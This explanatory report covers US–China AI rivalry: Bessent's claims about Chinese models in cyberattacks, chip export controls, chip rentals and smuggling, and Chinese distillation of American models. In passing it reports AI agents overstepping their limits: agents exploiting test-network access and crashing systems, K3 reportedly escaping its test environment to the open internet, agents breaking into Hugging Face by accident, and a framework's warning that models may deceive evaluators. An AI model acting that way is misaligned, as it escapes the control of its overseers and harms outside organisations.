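Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went well beyond the testers' findings on 20 November, when he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a milder version, in which he says only that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks.

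The milder version is plausible, given what GLM-5.2 and K3 could do in tests. The claim about all attacks is false, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models. That break-in was an accident, so it isn't evidence of which models criminals prefer, but it was an AI-based attack and one of the best documented.

Bessent had given an example eight days earlier at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Hackers had tampered with refrigerators in French supermarkets in October, and Bessent said, "That was a Chinese model." *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted a response from Huaqiao University professor Hu Qimu. Hu said that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence and that investigators should examine such incidents objectively.

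Hu's complaint is fair. Three days before Bessent spoke, France had blamed the supermarket refrigerator hacks on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In a five-page report, French agencies said the attack had damaged about 700 sites and caused at least 15 fires (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). They based their case on the servers behind the attack, its resemblance to the unit's earlier operations and traces of Farsi (The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*).

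The French findings don't disprove Bessent's claim, since Iranian hackers could have used a Chinese model. But they would hardly have needed one. Security experts thought the attack looked easy, and the company that made many of the refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, summarising a report in Ars Technica, says the hackers used a Chinese-made scanning tool to search the internet for connected refrigerators. Bessent may have meant this tool, but UA.News does not describe it as an AI model.

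He also told the Heritage audience that Chinese models have no guardrails. That is close to what the testers found for K3's cyber work, but it is wrong about GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests.

### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Outsiders have to rely on tests like these partly because Chinese companies publish few safety results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only 9 had results by launch, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

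SemiAnalysis counted a release only if the company published a figure or a substantive finding on something like harmful outputs, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions, which lowers the percentage because companies release many versions of each model. SemiAnalysis also cautions that companies may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, says that it evaluates safety and stages attacks on its own models. Without the same count for American companies, it is unclear from the 3.6% figure whether Chinese companies disclose less.

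Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber skills, agent security or safeguards. CAISI's findings on hijacking suggest that some of those results would have been good, so Z.ai may have had a reason other than hiding bad ones.

The Chinese government has become more explicit about the dangers than Chinese companies have. In September, a Chinese standards committee issued an AI safety framework that warns that models may deceive evaluators and acquire access or resources without permission.

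In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, examines what Chinese laboratories disclose when something goes wrong. Colville reports that their technical papers describe agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed and sometimes crashing internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation. Khanna's letter cites a report that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet, but that report came from an outside researcher.

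Colville also found that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower protection policy, and that the state limits what they may reveal. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Chinese rules from 2025 do require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. For those incidents, Beijing has already met the first condition that Triolo set for a working incident channel. The American companies' disclosures about their agents were largely voluntary, since no comprehensive federal law guarantees that the public will hear of such incidents.

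## Chips, spending and electricity in the two countries

How soon Chinese developers can build better models, and how many people they can serve, depends heavily on compute. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but it has changed the rules repeatedly. By late 2026 the United States had agreed to sell China a chip two generations old, but China was holding most of the shipments at the border.

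### Why compute limits both training and use

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the trade dispute, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If developers get 40% of that, the run takes about five weeks on 10,000 H200s. On 750 H200s it takes about 15 months, by which time the model would be out of date. Developers also use chips to test ideas before the main run, so a shortage slows research too.

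Running a trained model, known as inference, takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but the total grows with every user. In the same example, an agent that writes a million tokens would occupy an H200 for more than three minutes at top speed. Real speeds are often much lower because the chip has to keep fetching parameters from memory. American export rules therefore cover a chip's memory speed as well as its arithmetic speed.

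Chinese officials have tried to ease the competition for chips between training and inference. They told companies they could buy some H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, according to a report in The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

### Compute, money and power

Top American laboratories have an estimated 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, but the gap between the countries may be smaller. In a 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. But the survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and it counted clusters by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counted as Malaysia's. The United States certainly has more compute than China, but how much more is very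 uncertain.

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the largest cloud companies, most of them American, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its licensed data-centre sales to China were $2.4 billion, or 2.2% of its total data-centre sales.

Chinese companies would spend more if they could. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than half of what the big cloud companies spent with Nvidia in a record quarter. The orders suggest that Chinese companies are limited more by the supply of good chips than by money.

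Electricity is even less of a constraint for China, which generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice the American total. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, or about 0.04% of China's average output. Doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment would still keep it below 0.1%. The United States has many more chips to power and a smaller grid, so electricity could limit American growth first.

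### What the rules of 2022 to 2024 restricted

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted China's ability to obtain advanced chips, to build and maintain supercomputers, and to make advanced semiconductors itself, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). The rule on chips covered those that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with a slower connection, the A800 and H800, in China.

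In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap. Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* notes that the new rule dropped connection speed as a test. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

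The 2023 rules also covered companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent does. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, repeated this in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026).

In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, to its export controls. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said these rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. Since December 2025, American policy has roughly been to allow sales of finished chips to China while withholding the tools and memory needed to make them. This eases the pressure on Chinese AI developers but keeps it on Huawei and the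 factories that supply it.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) called it the most dramatic example yet of his push to relax the restrictions.

The legal change came in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, officials reviewed applications for such chips with a presumption of denial. Now they would decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, an exporter has to show that:

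- sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed the chips' specifications, by testing samples if it wishes

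The cap is looser than it sounds because it depends on American purchases of the same product. The more of an older chip Americans have bought, the more of it China may buy. The screening condition is also hard for the US government to check, since the buyer does the screening inside China.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, described how officials settled the detailed terms when four members of Congress questioned him behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports on a summary released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which sent back edits. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, then asked Teter to join a call with American agencies and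 explain the Chinese companies' position.

Commerce replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. That is a fair defence of consulting Nvidia, but not quite of asking it to relay the buyers' objections. It remains unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits, so the known evidence does not show that the Chinese companies weakened the conditions.

### From 3.4 million requests to few deliveries

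Official statements about H200 sales seem to contradict each other. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In November, the committee said the administration had approved almost 900,000 chips. Both statements can be true because they describe different stages of a sale:

| Stage | Chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters asked to sell (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million | Dec 2025 to May 2026 |
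| The US approved (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 | Dec 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chinese buyers had received (H200) | None | May 2026 |
| Chinese buyers had received (H200) | "Very few" | July 2026 |
| Beijing might let in, in total (H200) | Fewer than 200,000 | Reported in July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong (H200) | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Several internet companies had obtained (H200) | About 10,000 each | Early November 2026 |

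Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* gives the rounded approval total and the delivery reports for May and July. Vishal Mathur (2026) gives the exact total in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* and says the approved orders he lists are marked "not shipped" in the committee's records. A licence lets an exporter sell but does not oblige anyone to buy, and Chinese buyers also need their own government's permission.

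Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that the US approved all the chips Tencent, Baidu and BYD requested, but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 Alibaba requested. All four companies are now on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the list when the Commerce Department approved their licences. Tencent, which had been on it since January 2025, was approved for 150,000 chips.

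CNA's figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales. A year ago, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in mainland China, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would cover about 64,000 chips. Even if Nvidia received only half as much per chip, it would cover fewer than 130,000. The $2.4 billion also includes other chips in the H200's Hopper family, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). So either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, many of the chips reached Hong Kong another way, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

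Hong Kong also counts as part of China under American export rules, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has therefore already left American control, even though no laboratory on the mainland can use it. How much the policy has helped Chinese developers depends on the chips that got through, probably tens of thousands by November and perhaps somewhat more. The risk also depends on the stockpile, because Beijing could release it at any time.

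Further licensed deliveries now look unlikely. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not say why.

### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies have had two other ways to use American chips, and the legal one was to rent them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it was unclear whether the ban covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese companies. As Chinese purchases fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

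The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China a significant amount of computing power. It also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, where certain approved companies are exempt.

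According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H200s, which would need 15 months to complete the training run described earlier. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller clusters that are not linked to each other. These could be used to answer users' questions but would be poorly suited to training a frontier model.

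The rule also covers chips that data centres have already installed. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals outright. It also exempts the systems that recommend products and videos in online shops and on social media. This could help ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems, and inspectors may find it hard to tell whether chips leased for recommendations are being used to train something else.

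The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The forecast suggests how much Chinese companies were renting. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia's direct licensed sales to China would be worth less than $10 billion a year, so rented chips probably mattered much more than the H200 sales that attracted most of the political attention. Kress said that the rules would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting. If so, chips that Chinese developers might have rented will go to their competitors.

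The Commerce Department's rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may face a legal challenge. The department had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. The House passed a remote access bill, but the department issued its rule without waiting for a new law.

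The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or major source of supply. CNA's price reports show that the trade continued into late 2026, when sellers in mainland China were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) each. The United States has never cleared those chips for China.

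The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese customers. American authorities began investigating it for suspected smuggling in 2024, which it denies. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. Accounts differ on when Nvidia cut the company off. The Commerce and Justice departments said that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). According to the summary of Teter's testimony, Nvidia made the decision in October 2025, and he may not have told its other customers in Southeast Asia, so some may have continued to supply Megaspeed.

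### What China can make itself

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Over a later six-month period, the United States approved more than four times that many Nvidia and AMD chips for China. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but the comparison shows why opponents of the H200 decision thought its effect could be so large.

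In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028, and promised to double computing power with each new chip. The 960 is meant to do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format, about the same as Nvidia's H200. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, more than three years before Huawei plans to match it with a single chip. Huawei can narrow the gap by connecting more chips. This uses more electricity, which China has plenty of, but it also means Huawei must make more chips to get the same computing power.

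Chinese factories have difficulty making more chips because they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They use older machines and repeat some steps several times. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield, or the share of chips that work. Neither Huawei nor its main manufacturer, SMIC, publishes its yields, so outside forecasts of Chinese output differ widely.

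Memory supply could limit China's chip production even if yields improve. Huawei has said its new chips will use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, because of the controls on foreign supply. Nvidia is reserving memory years ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through long-term memory contracts. Chinese chipmakers would therefore have trouble buying enough foreign memory even if Washington lifted its restrictions.

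### Do the controls preserve the lead or help China catch up?

Prices are the best evidence that the controls have made compute scarce in China. By October an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers would not pay this much for an ageing chip if Huawei could supply a good substitute. But Beijing caused part of the increase by keeping out chips that Washington had approved.

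David Sacks, who defended the H200 sales, argued instead that keeping American chips out of China gives Huawei a protected market, profits and experience. He said America will have lost if Huawei's chips are everywhere in five years. Huang likewise called the controls a "failure" that had fuelled Huawei's rise (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Some proponents add that developers who cannot buy more compute have to get more from what they have, usually citing DeepSeek as an example.

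Stewart Baker, a former Homeland Security and National Security Agency official, told Free Malaysia Today that it was "a delusion" to think H200 sales would keep China dependent on American chips. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, said Beijing did not intend to depend on Nvidia whatever Washington decided. China's actions support their view. A policy China issued in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, set the goal of leading the world in every part of chipmaking by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted imports to protect demand for Chinese processors.

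This does not fully answer Sacks. The Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency before 2022, but Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy inferior Chinese chips until the controls made it harder to get Nvidia's. The events of 2026 show, however, that selling older chips will not undo the controls' effect, because Beijing can keep its companies buying Chinese chips.

The efficiency argument is weaker. Scarcity has probably made Chinese developers more inventive, but they publish many of their methods. An American laboratory with more compute can adopt the same methods and gain at least as much from them.

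Several developments in 2027 could help settle the question. If unofficial prices for Nvidia chips fell without a large rise in imports, that would suggest Chinese substitutes had become good enough. A frontier model trained entirely on Ascend chips would be even stronger evidence. If compute is holding Chinese developers back, those that relied on data centres in Southeast Asia should release weaker models, or release them later, once the rental rule's 90 days run out.

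The lag between Chinese and American models' benchmark scores would be a poor test of the export controls by itself. It averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025 while the controls tightened, which could mean that the controls failed or that China would have caught up without them. Chinese developers can also keep the lag short by learning from American models, even when compute is scarce. A compute shortage might show up first in slow service, high prices or fewer experiments.

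### Chips as a bargaining item

The US government has traded chip controls before. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and insisted the restriction was not up for discussion in trade talks. But in July it promised to license the exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the H20 had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", referring to talks in which China wanted technology and the United States wanted rare-earth minerals.

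Other concessions followed. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The H200 decision also came after trade negotiations. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found no additions to the blacklist in the first half of 2026, after 143 in 2025.

The administration has kept some limits on China's access to American AI technology. It did not approve Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to Barkha Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). It also released the remote access rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, though holding it back would have been easier diplomatically. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow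 up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the remote access rule, which suggests that Commerce did not lead the work. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

In these cases Washington was bargaining over minerals, market access and calmer relations, and none involved a Chinese promise to limit AI development. Chips could be part of such a deal, since they are among the few things China wants that the United States controls, but the H200 case suggests that older chips would win few concessions. Beijing would probably ask for Blackwell or Rubin chips, or for chipmaking machines, and any of these would shrink the lead that makes American officials willing to consider slowing down. China would also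 keep any chips already delivered if the agreement collapsed.

Congress may limit what a president can offer. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would give lawmakers oversight of AI chip sales to China and write the security conditions of the H200 rule into law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). Senators have proposed similar reviews of chip licences.

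## Evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs

A developer short of chips can get some of the benefit of a competitor's chips by distilling the competitor's models. In 2026 American companies and agencies accused eight Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The evidence that it happened is fairly strong, but nobody has shown how much of China's progress it explains.

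### How distillation works

A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible output. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for that, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so the student has to learn from the text alone. The most useful text is the reasoning the teacher writes out before it answers, which American developers now mostly hide. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write practice problems for it.

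*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, describes a small case. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Training on such answers takes little compute. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier would need about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train on 20 billion tokens of answers, a thousandth of what its first run on 20 trillion tokens takes. The developer also avoids much of the research needed to make a model answer that well. But it still has to pay for the first run, because distillation works poorly on a model that has had little training.

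Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate. Distilling another company's model isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The American complaint is therefore mainly about how Chinese developers obtained the outputs, allegedly through fake accounts, stolen credit cards and resellers that hid where requests came from.

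### What the Americans counted

In a memo to a House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' outputs and had disguised where their requests came from (The News International).

Anthropic published numbers eleven days later. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger counts for some of them. The daily averages here come from dividing those counts by the length of each period:

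| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
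| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – | – |

In June, Anthropic told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 640,000 a day. For Alibaba's total to reach 151 million by the end of July, the average after 5 June would have to be at least 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

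An exchange is not necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from some customers who used coding tools.

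If this is true, some people who tested Kimi or DeepSeek models through the companies' own services may have been testing Claude. That would make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. It could not have affected CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers.

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a broader charge, accusing entities mainly based in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American models' capabilities (PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026)). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. The list omitted Xiaomi and SenseTime but added StepFun, another startup. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory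 names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory dates the campaigns to late 2024 and says they targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. The advisory also says that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of data acquired this way.

CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They were more careful about Beijing's role, saying only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

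### Checks and replies

Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic says this information matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. But outsiders cannot check the counts without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that their distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it has long supported. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they may also have relied on what American companies told them, so their advisory may not be independent confirmation.

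The Reuters investigation is more independent. Its reporters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained on American models' outputs. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but it does not confirm the secret campaigns against Claude.

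The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and none of the six in the September advisory answered requests for comment. DeepSeek addressed an earlier accusation in 2025, when the journal Nature published its paper on R1. The company told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though R1's base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

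The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. Its embassy in Washington called the April charge "pure slander" (PC Gamer). In July, Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). In September, the commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

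Chinese officials were less combative in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

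### Original work in Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have also invented methods that others use. In 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO needs less computing power than earlier methods, which usually trained a second large model to estimate how good each answer would be. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, used a version of GRPO to train its open model Olmo 3.

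DeepSeek published another method that year, multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. It reported that its new model needed about 93% less memory for this data than its previous one. Such savings are especially useful to a developer with few chips. The leading American companies publish less about their methods, so it is hard to know how many of these ideas they have adopted.

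China also has many researchers who could produce more such work. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). These figures do not measure the quality of the researchers' work.

Reinforcement learning limits what distillation can do, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects points out that generating those attempts takes most of the compute and that another model's answers can't replace them. It says Chinese laboratories' published research shows they are very good at reinforcement learning. Another model can still help with the training. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, according to Anthropic's February report, and Alibaba used it to help build the environments in which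 its models practise.

### How much of Chinese progress depends on it

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend on distillation "in significant part".

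Interconnects was more sceptical in February. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's main training sets. It thought these tokens were enough to improve the later stages of training but not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities. It called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

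Anthropic's later counts weaken that argument's claim about volume. They total about 190 million exchanges, or 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens under the same assumption about exchange length. The real token total could be much lower if the exchanges were shorter. Volume is also a crude measure, since training on answers from the wrong teacher model can make a student model worse.

Two cases suggest that access to the newest American models matters to Chinese developers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards and turned to another American company's top model. GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. This sequence suggests that American models' outputs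 helped, but it doesn't show how good GLM-5.3 would have been without them.

Kratsios himself said that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). That would fit the wider gap on private tests, but training to the public tests would also explain that gap.

The evidence suggests that distillation helps several Chinese developers substantially with reasoning, coding and agent work, but that they could still build strong models without it. There isn't enough evidence to put a number on the effect, such as how many months distillation takes off their lag behind American developers. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without American models' answers and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found "significant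 uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which shows that distillation can improve a model but doesn't establish what effect it had on Qwen or Kimi.

### Attempts to stop it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that distillers now collect around 90 to 99% less data. The company now limits how Claude's reasoning can move between accounts, blocks requests that look like extraction, and bans or charges persistent offenders. It has lost revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. These figures are again Anthropic's own, and they leave out any distillation it fails to detect. Distillers can also move to other American models, as Zhipu did.

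The September advisory suggested that companies should secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in April that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

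Interconnects argues that distillation probably can't be fully prevented while companies sell access to their best models, and that restricting chips would do more. Kratsios predicted that developers who rely on distillation will struggle as detection improves. If he is right, Chinese models trained after October should fall further behind. But the new rule on renting chips took effect in November, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown in 2027.

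### What a slowdown would do to China

ChinaTalk's argument that an American slowdown would slow China too holds only if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models. During a slowdown, they could keep learning from the models already on sale, but would gain less as they caught up with those models. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation in their own field leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If Chinese developers depend only a little on American models, China would keep most of its speed and catch up.

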